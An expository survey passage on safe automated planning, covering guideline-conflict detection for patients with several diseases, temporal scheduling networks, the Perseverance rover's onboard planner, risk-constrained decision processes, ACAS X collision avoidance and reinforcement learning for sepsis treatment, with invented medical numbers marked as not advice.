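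Some protocols also forbid changing a treatment for particular reasons. One instructed doctors not to reduce the dose of etoposide in response to a raised level of bilirubin, which the liver clears from the blood. A doctor might still reduce it for some other reason, so the same plan could be acceptable or unacceptable depending on the reason for the reduction. A program would have to record the reason for each change to apply such rules, and Hammond and colleagues had not yet decided how to handle them.

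A change can also be harmless and still defeat the purpose of the treatment. Shahar and colleagues designed a language called Asbru in which guideline writers record their intentions along with the steps. In their example, a diabetic patient has high blood sugar at bedtime for the second time in a week. The guideline prescribes more insulin before dinner, but the doctor tells the patient to eat less carbohydrate at dinner. The recorded intention is to avoid more than two such episodes a week, and the program's knowledge base shows that both measures lower blood sugar. The program can therefore accept the doctor's change and go on giving useful advice. The safety rules of OaSiS would not have settled whether the change served the guideline's intention, because they cover only harm and lost effectiveness.

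### Patients with two diseases

Infection during chemotherapy is common enough for a cancer protocol to mention it, but a second, unrelated disease usually has its own guideline, written without the first disease in mind. *Drug-disease and drug-drug interactions*, a review of 12 British national guidelines, points out that most guidelines are written as though each patient had a single condition. A doctor who follows several at once may prescribe a harmful combination. The review attributes 6.5% of unplanned British hospital admissions to adverse drug events. Interactions between drugs account for a considerable share of those events, and doctors could predict and prevent many of them.

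One way to detect conflicts is to translate the guidelines into logic. Suppose one guideline recommends a drug to patients who meet condition C₁, and another forbids it to patients who meet C₂. A program called a solver checks whether a patient could meet both conditions (C₁ ∧ C₂). If so, the recommendations conflict, and the solver then checks whether a patient could meet each condition without the other. If neither is possible, the guidelines contradict each other about exactly the same patients. If only one is possible, one guideline covers a special case of the other. If both are possible, the conflict is local, meaning that it affects only patients who meet both conditions. The gentamicin conflict is local, since most people with infections are not taking cisplatin.

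Xie and Du (2026), in *Neuro-Symbolic Resolution of Recommendation Conflicts in Multimorbidity Clinical Guidelines*, applied this test to 12 Chinese guidelines on SGLT2 inhibitors, a class of diabetes drugs. A language model translated the recommendations, an expert corrected the translations, and the solver compared them in pairs. Over 90% of the conflicts (2,442 pairs) were local. In one, a guideline on kidney disease favoured the drug for long-term protection, while another advised against it for patients with low blood pressure. This conflict appears only when the two guidelines are read together. The solver tests only whether a patient covered by both recommendations is logically possible, so the number of pairs is not a count of dangers to real patients.

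Before correction, 80.1% of the 565 translated rules were exactly right. More than half of the errors came from lost context. For example, a recommendation from a chapter on type 2 diabetes might become a rule for everyone because the sentence did not mention diabetes. Even with these errors, the system found conflicts far better than language models working alone. Its F1 score, which combines how many conflicts a system finds with how many of its findings are correct, was 0.861, compared with 0.298 for GPT-5. The comparison somewhat favours the system because Xie and Du built the test set from its output, after experts had corrected it, so the test probably left out conflicts that the system had overlooked. GPT-5 is also well behind the models of late 2026.

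*ROAD2H* describes a system for patients who have chronic lung disease combined with heart or kidney disease. Each recommendation records what the treatment should raise or lower, and the system uses these effects to detect when one treatment works against another. This resembles the rule about worsening a side effect, and nobody has to list every dangerous pair of drugs in advance.

Once a conflict is detected, the patient still needs a workable plan. *MitPlan* (2021) treats the repair as a planning problem in PDDL. The program represents each guideline as a graph of decisions and actions with a goal at the end, and the planner has to reach the goal of every graph without any known harmful interaction. Experts supply the interactions and their repairs. In the running example, an entry might be "if the plan contains both cisplatin and gentamicin, replace gentamicin with another antibiotic,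 at a cost of 10". The planner follows the cancer protocol and the infection guideline side by side, finds both drugs in the plan, and replaces the gentamicin. If several repairs would work, it chooses the one with the lowest cost.

MitPlan was first tested on two invented diseases whose treatments shared an action. The planner found the interaction and replaced the action. The next test used patient cases from an older system that worked by proving theorems. *Comprehensive mitigation framework for concurrent application of multiple clinical practice guidelines*, by Wilk, Michalowski and colleagues, describes that system. The cases combined chronic kidney disease, high blood pressure and atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. The test checked only whether MitPlan could find a plan for each patient, and it did. This shows that a general-purpose planner can do the work of the older system,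 but not that the plans were good for patients.

Repairs can cause new conflicts, because the replacement drug may interact with something else. MitPlan at first made one repair at a time and ran the planner again after each, so the result could depend on the order of the repairs. A later version includes all possible repairs in a single search, so it may choose an expensive drug early on if the cheap one would force a costly repair later. It can also weigh money against the burden on the patient. In an example with drugs that prevent blood clots, warfarin cost about $55 a year and dabigatran about $1,200, but warfarin needed regular blood tests. The planner chose warfarin when it was set to minimize only cost, and dabigatran when it was set to minimize only burden.

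The planner uses these weights only to choose between plans that have no known interactions, so it will not accept a known interaction because a plan is cheaper. But it cannot avoid an interaction that nobody has entered.

Doctors may also not want a merged plan. *Predicting future state for adaptive clinical pathway management* (2020) describes a hospital system whose developers intended to combine the plans for all of a patient's diseases automatically. The doctors they worked with preferred to take responsibility only for diseases within their own expertise, so the developers kept the plans separate and had the program check them against each other whenever someone added a plan or the patient's condition changed. Each doctor stays in charge of a plan they understand, but someone still has to settle the conflicts.

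*Lessons Learned from Evaluation of LLM based Multi-agents in Safer Therapy Recommendation* (2025) reports that the older methods for combining guidelines are safe and easy to explain but require a lot of expert labour. One of them, GoCom, uses protocols written in PROforma and needs experts to label the clinical goals by hand. Bottrighi, Piovesan and Terenziani (2023) compared six methods in *A community-of-practice-based evaluation methodology for knowledge intensive computational methods* and found that none offered a comprehensive solution. In August 2025, Wang, Wang and colleagues were still setting out how they would build and test a framework of this kind in *Guideline-Based Clinical Decision Support Framework for Multimorbidity*.

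### Whether patients benefit

There is more evidence for single diseases. Fox lists trials of PROforma programs for prescribing, assessing genetic risk, reading X-ray images and treating childhood leukaemia, and writes that all showed measurable benefits. In his best example, a program for hospital teams treating breast cancer made recommendations that followed best practice significantly more often than the team's own decisions. General practitioners in New Zealand also used PROforma routinely, as did Britain's National Health Service in a symptom checker.

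Fox was the language's main developer, and he describes better decisions, not longer lives or fewer injuries. At least one of the trials, on family histories of breast and ovarian cancer, used simulated cases. Routine use shows that the technology is practical on a large scale, but provides little evidence about its safety.

Newer systems let a language model read the guidelines directly, which avoids most of the work of encoding them. *Towards Conversational AI for Disease Management* (2025) compared one such system, AMIE, with primary care doctors over three visits. AMIE's treatments matched the guidelines in 89% to 93% of cases, and the doctors' treatments matched them in 75% to 81%. This comparison, too, measures agreement with guidelines, not whether the treatment harmed anyone.

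## Scheduling the steps in time

The planner in the search example returned the plan *test, hydrate, infuse, other-antibiotic*, which has an order but no times. In that model the fact *hydrated* stays true until the infusion, so the agent could hydrate the patient on Monday and infuse the cisplatin on Tuesday, long after the fluids had stopped protecting the patient. A schedule can therefore be unsafe even if every action is safe and the order is right. Timing can also affect how well a treatment works. Hammond and colleagues mention a belief that the cancer drug ifosfamide is more effective when given daily for five days than as a single dose.

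### Simple temporal networks

Dechter, Meiri and Pearl (1991), in *Temporal constraint networks*, set out the usual way to represent limits on time. A simple temporal network consists of events, each a single point in time, and bounds on the time between pairs of events. An action that lasts for a while needs two events, its start and its end. The cisplatin example has four events:

- S, the start of hydration
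- C, the start of the cisplatin infusion
- E, the end of the infusion
- G, the first dose of gentamicin

In hours, the rules are 2 ≤ C − S ≤ 4, 1 ≤ E − C ≤ 3 and G − E ≥ 24. The numbers are invented, and none of this is medical advice.

Suppose that treatment of the infection has to begin within 26 hours of S. To see whether a schedule exists, write each relevant bound as an upper limit on a difference, reversing the signs of the lower bounds:

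G − S ≤ 26
E − G ≤ −24
C − E ≤ −1
S − C ≤ −2

Adding the four lines gives 0 on the left and −1 on the right. Since 0 is not less than −1, no schedule exists. The earliest time for gentamicin is 2 + 1 + 24 = 27 hours after S, which is an hour too late. The scheduler has to report this to the planner, which must choose a different antibiotic.

The same calculation works on a graph. Each bound Y − X ≤ *w* becomes an arrow from X to Y with length *w*, which may be negative. The four bounds above form a loop from S through G, E and C back to S, with a total length of −1. A loop whose total length is below zero is called a negative cycle. A network is consistent, meaning some schedule satisfies all its bounds, if and only if its graph has no negative cycle.

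The addition above proves half of this theorem. For the other half, suppose there is no negative cycle, and let *d*(X) be the length of the shortest path from S to X. If an arrow of length *w* leads from X to Y, then *d*(Y) ≤ *d*(X) + *w*, because going through X is one way to reach Y. So *d*(Y) − *d*(X) ≤ *w*, which is the original bound. Setting each event's time to its distance from S therefore gives a valid schedule, in which each event happens as late as possible. Shortest paths back to S give the earliest times.

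The Bellman–Ford algorithm is a standard way to find these distances. It starts with a distance of 0 for S and infinity for the other events, then goes through all the arrows repeatedly, shortening any distance that an arrow can shorten. With *n* events, *n* − 1 rounds are enough. If a distance still shrinks in the next round, the graph has a negative cycle. With *m* bounds, the running time grows in proportion to *mn*, so even large networks are quick to check.

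### Durations the agent does not control

With a deadline of 28 hours, the loop has length +1, so the network is consistent. The agent could start the infusion at hour 2, end it at hour 3 and give gentamicin at hour 27. But this assumes the agent can choose how long the infusion takes. If the pump runs slowly, the infusion may last three hours, and gentamicin then has to wait until hour 29.

A simple temporal network with uncertainty treats such a duration separately. The agent decides when the infusion starts, but something outside its control determines when it ends, within known limits. Cairo, Hunsberger and Rizzi (2018), in *Faster Dynamic Controllability Checking for Simple Temporal Networks with Uncertainty*, allow for an adversary choosing the duration. The network is dynamically controllable if the agent has a strategy that bases each decision only on what has already happened and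 satisfies every bound, however long the uncontrolled steps take within their limits.

For the cisplatin example, the test is to measure the loop again with the longest infusion in place of the shortest.

| Deadline for gentamicin | Loop with a 1-hour infusion | Loop with a 3-hour infusion | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26 hours | −1 | −3 | No schedule exists |
| 28 hours | +1 | −1 | A schedule exists only if the infusion takes 2 hours or less |
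| 30 hours | +3 | +1 | The agent can always succeed |

With 30 hours, the agent can start the infusion at hour 2, wait for it to end, and give gentamicin 24 hours after that, no later than hour 29. It must start the infusion by hour 3, because a three-hour infusion that began at hour 4 would delay gentamicin to hour 31. A scheduler that assumed it could choose how long the infusion takes would accept a start at hour 4.

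In this case, the agent could also fix both times in advance, with the infusion at hour 2 and gentamicin at hour 29. A network is strongly controllable if a fixed schedule always works for it. If the agent waits for E instead, the patient gets gentamicin earlier, at hour 27, when the infusion is short.

Some tasks cannot have a fixed schedule. *Recent algorithmic advances in simple temporal networks with uncertainty* (Hunsberger and Posenato, 2025) gives the example of a technician who drives to a client in 20 to 40 minutes and must start work within 10 minutes of arriving. The arrival time varies by 20 minutes, so no start time chosen in advance works for every possible arrival time. The job takes 30 to 90 minutes and must fit between 10:00 and noon and end within 135 minutes of the technician's departure. The technician can meet all these limits by leaving at 9:30 and starting work on arrival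 or at 10:00, whichever is later.

In other cases, the agent would have to predict the future. If a porter must arrive between 60 and 30 minutes before the infusion ends, there is a right moment for every possible duration, but the agent cannot tell when that moment is. Such a network is only weakly controllable. If the rule is relaxed so that the porter may come at any time from an hour before the end, the agent has a strategy again. It can have the porter arrive two hours after the infusion starts, or as soon as the infusion ends, if that is earlier. Cairo and colleagues describe algorithms that derive such conditional waits from the bounds.

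### What the check costs

The first algorithm for testing dynamic controllability had a running time that depended on the size of the numbers in the bounds. Later ones reduced the time to the order of *n*⁵, then *n*⁴ and *n*³. Cairo and colleagues improved on this with an algorithm called RUL⁻, which takes time

O(*mn* + *k*²*n* + *kn* log *n*)

where *k* is the number of uncontrolled durations. For 1,000 events, 10,000 bounds and 30 uncontrolled durations, the formula gives about 11 million, compared with a billion for *n*³, ignoring constant factors. In 2025, Hunsberger and Posenato still listed this as the fastest known method. Their own variant, RUL2021, has the same worst case but is about ten times faster in practice.

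These algorithms return only yes or no, and a hospital that gets a "no" needs to know which rules conflict. Hunsberger and Posenato's newer program, findSRNC, returns the cycle of conflicting rules with the same amount of computation. For the 28-hour deadline, the cycle contains the deadline, the 24-hour wait, the longest infusion time and the minimum hydration time. Relaxing any of them by one hour would make the schedule possible, but a program that chooses the easiest repair might shorten the 24-hour wait, which protects the kidneys. Somebody therefore has to mark the safety limits as fixed. That leaves the longest infusion time, which a more reliable pump might reduce, and perhaps the deadline, if a doctor agrees.

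A complete strategy would need a reaction to every combination of durations, and the number of combinations grows exponentially. Agents therefore work out their reactions as events occur. *Dynamic Controllability of STNUs* (Hunsberger, 2013) describes the basic step for networks without uncertainty, in which the program fixes the time of each event when it happens and updates the earliest and latest times of the others. To keep these updates fast, a program can first convert the network into a form with as few bounds as possible. Hunsberger and Posenato found an error in a published algorithm for this conversion, and their corrected version is slower than the original was supposed to be.

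Treatment also depends on test results, because the agent may give the dose only if the blood count is high enough. Hunsberger, Posenato and Combi (2012), in *The Dynamic Controllability of Conditional STNs with Uncertainty*, combined such conditions with uncontrolled durations, partly because medical treatment needs both. Checking a plan with such conditions takes much more computation. *Dynamic Controllability of Conditional Simple Temporal Networks is PSPACE-complete* (2016) places the check in a class of problems for which no known algorithm is fast in every case. *Complexity Bounds for the Controllability of Temporal Networks* (2019) classifies many other extensions by their difficulty and advises modellers on the trade-offs. For a single course of treatment with a few tests, a program may still be able to check every branch.

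### Sampling as an alternative

Some researchers consider this machinery unnecessary for everyday tasks. Kiesel and Ruml (ICAPS, *Proceedings of the 2nd Workshop on Planning and Robotics*, 2014) discuss an office robot that needs between one and ten minutes to pick up someone's keys. If its planner assumes the shortest time, the robot may be late, and if it assumes the longest, the robot may end up waiting. Their planner randomly samples how events might turn out, solves each sample as an ordinary planning problem, and takes the action with the best average result. It then observes what happened and repeats the process. Kiesel and Ruml found this approach much easier to build and good enough for many simple tasks.

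But the method gives no guarantee. A sample may contain no slow infusions, and a good average can include a few patients who are harmed. The planner also solves each sample as if it knew all the durations in advance, so in the porter example it would find a perfect arrival time every time, which no real strategy can do. Sampling is reasonable for fetching keys, but a minimum wait between two drugs that damage the kidneys needs a bound that always holds.

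### Chairs, nurses and power

Patients share chairs and nurses, so schedules that are safe for each patient may not be workable for the ward as a whole. Total demand for a resource must never exceed the supply. A chair becomes available again after use, but energy used from a battery has to be replaced by recharging.

When patients share equipment, scheduling involves choices that a simple temporal network cannot express. If two patients need the same chair for three hours each, their starting times *a* and *b* must satisfy either *b* − *a* ≥ 3 or *a* − *b* ≥ 3. The kidney rule has the same form once it also covers gentamicin given before cisplatin, a case found missing in the hazard analysis. Gentamicin must then be given either long enough before the cisplatin infusion or at least 24 hours after it. Dechter and colleagues split such a problem into simple networks, one for each combination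 of choices. Each network is easy to check, but there can be a great many of them, since even ten patients can use one chair in 3,628,800 different orders.

Sharing resources can also make one patient's delay dangerous for another. Suppose patient A's infusion starts at 10:00 and ends between 11:00 and 13:00. Patient B needs the same chair next, and B's infusion must start 2 to 4 hours after B begins hydration on the ward.

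| B's hydration starts | B's infusion may start | If A finishes at 11:00 | If A finishes at 13:00 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8:00 | 10:00 to 12:00 | B starts at once | B misses the permitted period |
| 9:00 | 11:00 to 13:00 | B starts at once | B starts with no time to spare |
| 10:00 | 12:00 to 14:00 | The chair is empty for 1 hour | B starts with 1 hour to spare |
| 11:00 | 13:00 to 15:00 | The chair is empty for 2 hours | B starts with 2 hours to spare |

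Slack is the amount of time by which a step can be late without breaking a constraint. A margin is slack that the scheduler reserves on purpose. Hydrating B at 9:00 is enough if the three-hour limit on A's infusion is reliable, but B would be late if a nurse needed ten minutes to clean the chair. Hydrating at 10:00 protects against this but may leave the chair empty for an hour. The margin protects against durations outside the model, so its size depends on how much people trust the stated limits.

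### A scheduler on Mars

Hunsberger and Posenato cite uses of these networks in patient scheduling and treatment planning, but give no results from hospitals. Detailed figures are available for NASA's Perseverance rover, which has used a program called the Onboard Planner to schedule its own work since October 2023. The earlier Mars rovers followed fixed sequences with generous margins. *In OBP We Trust* (Parjan and Gaines, 2024) cites a study of the Curiosity rover in which activities used 28% less than their allotted resources on average.

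Energy is the Perseverance rover's most limited resource. The rover uses more power when awake than its nuclear generator supplies, so it sleeps to recharge its battery. Its motors and instruments must also reach a safe temperature before use, and heating them takes longer in the cold. Operators on Earth send the rover a list of activities with priorities, permitted times and dependencies.

The scheduler takes the activities in order of priority and puts each one where there is enough time and energy. It never goes back to change an earlier choice, so it may leave out an activity that would have fitted if the others were arranged differently. Parjan and Gaines explain that this saves computing time on a 133 MHz processor that the planner shares with the rest of the rover's software.

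A second program starts the activities. It can bring an activity forward if the previous one ends early, or delay it if the motors are still cold. If the delay becomes too long, it cancels the start and requests a new schedule from the scheduler. Making a schedule takes time, so the scheduler does not change any activity that is about to begin. According to *Trusted AI on Mars* (Chien, 2025), the scheduler also runs when the rover wakes, when an activity fails, when one ends much earlier or later than expected, and at set intervals. In a later talk with the same title, Chien (2026) reported that by December 2025 the planner had managed over 700 Martian days and revised the schedule 16 times a day on average.

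*Robotic Operations During Perseverance's First Extended Mission* (Verma, Maimone and colleagues, 2025) describes a day when part of the robotic arm took nearly 30 minutes longer to warm up than the models predicted. Under the old system, the first arm movement would have failed, as had happened in eight similar cases before. The new planner waited, and both the arm activity and a later drive went ahead. In its first year, the planner also added nearly 800 metres of driving by starting drives earlier and letting them run longer.

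Over the same year, the planner saved about 10% of the generator's output, but the rover could not use about half of the saving. The unused half was more than twice the energy the rover used for driving. One reason was that operators on Earth still relied on conservative models, so they asked for less work than the rover could have done. The battery's lowest charge that year was over 12% above the permitted minimum. Operators have since added optional activities that run only if time and energy are left over. In an informal count over more than 300 Martian days, Chien found that 96% of these ran successfully.

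According to *Mars 2020 Simple Planner Operations Rollout* (Waldram, 2025), 25 of the 159 incident reports that the mission had recorded since October 2023 were connected with the new planning system. None of the 25 forced the team to return to fixed sequences. At first the planner could only stretch, shrink and shift activities, but the team later allowed it to reorder them.

These figures all come from the laboratory that built the planner, and the extra driving is an estimate because nobody could run the same days under the old system. Still, two years of daily use are strong evidence that a simple scheduler can cope with delays and protect a valuable machine. They are weaker evidence for medicine, because a patient whose hydration has started has only a few hours, and leaving out a dose might do harm. The rover can usually go to sleep and try again the next day, and it can leave out a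 low-priority photograph without harm.

### Moving the later steps after a delay

The rover's fixed sequences were fragile partly because they tied activities to clock times, and ward staff can make the same mistake. Suppose the infusion starts at noon and normally takes two hours, so someone enters "gentamicin at 14:00 tomorrow". If the infusion ends at 15:00, that dose comes an hour too early. The rule G − E ≥ 24 avoids the problem because the 24 hours start at the actual end of the infusion, provided that someone records that time.

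The agent also needs to know what to do with later steps when an earlier one fails. Parjan and Gaines describe dependencies that require an earlier activity to have succeeded, and others that only require it to have ended. In one of their tests, the scheduler dropped an activity that depended on the success of one that had failed, but later activities with looser dependencies still ran. In the cisplatin example, the infusion should require successful hydration. The wait before gentamicin should start when the infusion ends, even if it stops early, because the patient will still have received some cisplatin.

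Delays use up slack, so the agent has to recheck the remaining bounds after each one. If hydration started at 8:00 and the chair is still occupied at noon, the infusion can no longer start within the four-hour limit. A scheduler that can only change when steps happen then has no safe schedule left. The agent must find another chair before noon, or ask a doctor whether to repeat the hydration or postpone the dose.

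## Limiting risk when outcomes are uncertain

The scheduler could guarantee the wait before gentamicin because the infusion never takes longer than three hours. Nobody can set a similar limit on the damage cisplatin does. Any dose might cause kidney failure in some patient, and an untreated tumour is dangerous too, so a planner that accepted only plans certain to be safe would reject every plan. The planner instead needs a limit on the probability of harm or on the average harm expected.

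### Markov decision processes

The usual model for choosing actions with uncertain results is the Markov decision process (MDP). It consists of states, actions, a probability *P*(*s*′ | *s*, *a*) that action *a* in state *s* leads to state *s*′, and a reward *r*(*s*, *a*). The probabilities depend only on the current state and action, so the state has to include anything from the past that still matters. The agent cannot know in advance which states it will reach, so it needs a policy, π, which gives an action for every state. The planner looks for the policy with the highest expected total reward,

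E[Σ γᵗ *r*(*sₜ*, *aₜ*)]

where a discount factor γ below 1 makes later rewards count less. Discounting is a poor way to treat harm. If γ is 0.9, kidney failure in the sixth cycle of treatment counts only 59% as much as in the first. A course of treatment has a last step, so the planner can simply set γ to 1.

Suppose a patient will have two cycles of cisplatin, with these invented probabilities:

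| Kidneys before the dose | Dose | No change | Become impaired | Fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | Full | 95% | 4% | 1% |
| Impaired | Full | 90% | – | 10% |
| Impaired | Lower | 98% | – | 2% |

A patient who always gets the full dose has a 1% chance of kidney failure in the first cycle. The second cycle adds 1.35 percentage points (95% × 1% from normal kidneys plus 4% × 10% from impaired ones), for a total of 2.35%. Lowering the dose when the kidneys are impaired reduces the total to 2.03%.

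### Expected cost and chance constraints

A constrained MDP measures harm separately from reward, as a cost *c*(*s*, *a*). The planner maximises the expected reward among the policies that satisfy

E[Σ γᵗ *c*(*sₜ*, *aₜ*)] ≤ *d*

Unlike a penalty, which a large enough reward can outweigh, the limit *d* applies whatever the reward.

A chance constraint limits a probability instead:

P(the agent reaches a hazardous state) ≤ δ

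It can also apply to a total cost, by requiring that the probability of exceeding some threshold be at most δ. The table shows the result of applying each kind of limit to three policies.

| Result of the policy | Expected cost | Probability of a cost above 10 | Expected cost at most 1? | Probability at most 0.5%? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A certain cost of 1 | 1 | 0 | Yes | Yes |
| A 1% chance of a cost of 100 | 1 | 1% | Yes | No |
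| A 0.4% chance of a cost of 10,000 | 40 | 0.4% | No | Yes |

If a cost of 1 is a day of nausea and 100 is kidney failure, a day of nausea for everyone counts the same under the expected-cost limit as kidney failure for one patient in a hundred. The chance constraint separates those two policies, but it allows the third policy because it does not limit how far the cost exceeds the threshold. A planner can apply both limits.

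A constrained MDP can limit the probability of failure if its only cost is 1, incurred the first time the kidneys fail, and the discount factor γ is 1. The expected cost then equals the probability of failure, so a limit on the expected cost also limits that probability. Ono, Williams and Blackmore (2014), in *Probabilistic Planning for Continuous Dynamic Systems under Bounded Risk*, object that constrained MDPs cannot guarantee such a limit, which is true when costs vary in size or add up over time.

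When the probabilities are known, a planner can solve a constrained MDP as a linear program, a standard type of problem with fast solution methods. A limit on the distribution of the total cost is harder to handle because it depends on the whole course of events. *Learning Chance-Constrained MDPs with Bellman Distributional Certificates* (Lu and Yi, 2026) handles it by adding the unused part of the allowance to the state. If the policy allows 10 units of strain on the kidneys and the patient has had 7, the state records that 3 remain. The planner can then work out the probability of exceeding the allowance one step at a time, as in the two-cycle example. The allowance is rounded down and each cost is rounded up, so any resulting error overstates the risk.

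The probabilities are usually estimated from data. Lu and Yi's method therefore uses the least favourable probabilities that still fit the data reasonably well, and reports the problem as unresolved if no policy meets the limit under them. They proved that, with high probability, any policy it returns meets the real limit. The data needed grows with 1/ρ², where ρ is the safety margin below δ, so halving the margin takes about four times as much data. Their proof assumes a program that can find the best policy, and that program may be slow.

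### A risk budget for six cycles

Suppose that a patient and doctor accept at most a 5% chance of a severe event over six cycles of treatment. A risk of 1% per cycle looks low enough. But if the risks are independent, the chance of at least one severe event is

1 − 0.99⁶ ≈ 5.9%

which breaks the limit. A risk of 0.83% per cycle keeps it, because six times 0.83% is just under 5%. This calculation uses the union bound, also known as Boole's inequality: the probability that at least one of several events happens is never more than the sum of their probabilities. The sum can be too high, since it counts a patient who has two severe events twice, but it can't be too low.

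The union bound does not require the risks to be independent, which they seldom are in medicine. If the risk is 1% per cycle, the total is 1% if the same patients would react badly every time, but 6% if different patients react in each cycle. Assuming independence here would only raise the permitted risk per cycle from 0.83% to 0.85%.

Ono and colleagues calculated how cautious the bound can be. If all *N* events always happen together, the true risk is 1/*N* of the budget, so a six-cycle plan with a permitted risk of 5% would have a true risk of 0.83%. They expect most practical problems to be closer to the other extreme, where the events never coincide and the bound is exact. For example, a vehicle cannot hit two separate obstacles at once. The overlap may be larger in chemotherapy, because a patient has the same kidneys in every cycle.

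The risk budget has to cover the whole course, even if the agent replans. An agent that allowed itself a new 5% before each of the six cycles, and used all of it on the next dose, could reach a total risk of about 26%. After three cycles at 0.83% each, the agent has only 2.5% left for the other three, although nothing has gone wrong.

### Spending the budget where it helps most

The planner need not divide the 5% risk budget equally among the six cycles. Suppose a full dose carries a 1.2% risk and a lower dose 0.4%. If each cycle has an equal share of 0.83%, the patient can never have a full dose, and six lower doses carry a total risk of only 2.4%. If the shares can differ, the planner can give three full doses and three lower ones, for a total risk of 4.8%. It should give the full doses in the cycles where they are most effective against the tumour.

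Ono and colleagues illustrate what they call risk allocation with a racing car that may have at most a 0.1% chance of hitting a wall. Keeping the same distance from the wall throughout wastes time. A good driver goes close to the wall at the corner, where this shortens the route, and stays well away from it on the straight, where going closer gains nothing.

Their program, the p-Sulu Planner, chooses the route and the risk shares together. It turns each share into a margin, the distance the planned route must keep from the obstacle. If errors in position follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of one metre, a 1% risk requires a margin of 2.3 metres and a 0.01% risk requires 3.7 metres. In one example, a small automated aircraft has to pass through a scenic area on its way to Bedford, Massachusetts. The plan may have up to a 1% chance of missing the scenic area, but only a 0.0001%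 chance of entering a storm or a no-fly zone. Because the limits are separate, the planner cannot use the 1% allowance to accept a higher risk of entering either one. Ono and colleagues tested the planner only in simulation, and its guarantees depend on the errors being normally distributed.

### Aircraft collision avoidance

The most thoroughly studied use of an MDP for safety is ACAS X, a system that tells pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has been developing it to replace TCAS, which large passenger aircraft must carry. TCAS extends the current flight paths in straight lines and assumes a standard response from the pilot. In 2002, two aircraft collided over Überlingen in Germany after one crew followed air traffic control instead of TCAS. *Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (Kochenderfer, Holland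 and Chryssanthacopoulos, 2012) uses the accident to argue for a model that gives a probability to each of many possible pilot responses.

In their MDP, the state describes the positions and speeds of both aircraft, and the actions are the possible instructions, including none. A near-collision has a large cost, an instruction to the pilot has a small one, and reversing an instruction has its own cost. The planner finds the best actions by dynamic programming, which starts at the moment of possible collision and works backwards:

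*Vₜ*(*s*) = minₐ [*c*(*s*, *a*) + Σ *P*(*s*′ | *s*, *a*) *Vₜ*₊₁(*s*′)]

The penalty for an action is its immediate penalty plus the average penalty of the states it may lead to, weighted by their probabilities. For each state, the planner keeps the action with the lowest penalty, then moves one step further back. The full calculation takes about ten minutes on a desktop computer, although there are more possible flight paths than particles in the universe. The aircraft consults the resulting table every second.

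Some of the resulting advice surprised TCAS engineers. For instance, if two aircraft are at nearly the same height, ACAS X may delay an instruction until it is clear which will end up higher, because an earlier instruction might have to be reversed.

ACAS X uses costs, rather than δ, to weigh the risk of a near-collision against the number of alerts. If a near-collision cost 1,000 and an alert cost 1, an alert would be worthwhile only if it lowered the probability of a near-collision by more than 0.1 percentage points. The developers controlled the overall risk from outside the MDP. Over six rounds, they simulated many encounters, compared the results with their targets and adjusted the system. In the simulations, the risk of a near-collision with ACAS X was 4.8% of what it would be with no system, compared with 9.0% for TCAS. ACAS X also gave 40% fewer alerts than TCAS overall, but 38% more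 when aircraft were approaching parallel runways, a situation that the model did not include.

A system with low average risk can still give bad advice in particular situations. Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues (2015), in *Formal Verification of ACAS X, an Industrial Airborne Collision Avoidance System*, looked for such cases. They defined a near-collision as two aircraft coming within 500 feet of each other horizontally and 100 feet vertically. For each instruction, they proved from which positions a pilot following it in any permitted way would avoid a near-collision. They then compared these safe regions with the table's advice at all 648.6 billion points.

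Assuming that pilots take three seconds to react, at 2.3% of the points (about 15 billion) ACAS X gave advice that was not provably safe, although another instruction would have been. The other 97.7% include points where no instruction could be proved safe. In one of the 15 billion cases, an aircraft was climbing and would have passed the other safely, but ACAS X told the pilot not to climb, which led to a near-collision about 20 seconds later. The main cause was a poor estimate of when the aircraft would meet, which the developers then began to improve.

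Many of the 15 billion cases were less serious than they seem, because the test assumed that the pilot would follow the first instruction forever, whereas ACAS X can correct its instruction a second later. *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for Safe Advisories* (Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues, 2016) allowed for one later instruction. Between 32 million and 899 million cases remained, depending on how quickly and sharply the pilot was assumed to react. At another 11 to 14 billion points, no instruction met the conditions for safety. These figures are not accident rates, because some points are more likely to occur in flight than others. The analysis also assumed that both aircraft's positions were known exactly and that the other aircraft flew straight. It did not check the advice that ACAS X calculates between the points.

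ACAS X has since come into use. According to FlightGlobal, European law has allowed large aircraft to carry the airliner version instead of TCAS since March 2025. ACAS X would not have prevented the collision over the Potomac in Washington that year. An FAA official told investigators that both systems do not give climb or descend instructions at low altitude, so the crew would have received only a warning of nearby traffic.

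### Learning sepsis treatment from records

No model of a patient with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, is as good as engineers' models of how aircraft move. Doctors give fluids and, if blood pressure stays too low, drugs called vasopressors to raise it. The right balance between the two is uncertain, and over 40% of hospital patients with septic shock die, according to *Artificial intelligence in health care*. The article describes the AI Clinician, a program from Imperial College London that used reinforcement learning to learn to recommend these treatments. In reinforcement learning, a program learns a policy from the rewards that follow actions.

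Brant, Kennedy and colleagues (2021), in *Machine learning-guided early treatment of sepsis*, give a compact example of the design. They took records from 14 hospitals, divided each patient's treatment into four-hour steps, and grouped similar conditions into states. An action combined one of five levels of fluid with one of five levels of vasopressor, which makes 25 choices. The reward favoured survival for 90 days. The program then estimated the value *Q* of each choice in each state from

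*Q*(*s*, *a*) = E[*r* + γ maxₐ′ *Q*(*s*′, *a*′)]

so that a dose is worth its immediate reward plus the value of the best choice afterwards.

Records of past care cannot show what an untried dose would have done. Taking the maximum estimated value makes this problem worse, because it favours doses whose values are overestimated, and overestimates are most likely where there are few records. In the data behind *A Reinforcement Learning Model for Optimal Treatment Strategies in Intensive Care*, 20 of the 25 treatment choices include a vasopressor, but doctors made those choices only about 15% of the time. Doctors also gave no treatment about 25% of the time, and all the learned policies chose this less often. The policies may have found a real improvement, but the records provide less evidence for the doses they preferred.

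Even for doses that doctors did use, comparisons can mislead. *Reinforcement Learning for Clinical Decision Support in Critical Care*, a review, describes a study in which mortality was lowest when the doctor's dose matched the program's. The program might have been right, or doctors might have given unusual doses to patients who were already more likely to die.

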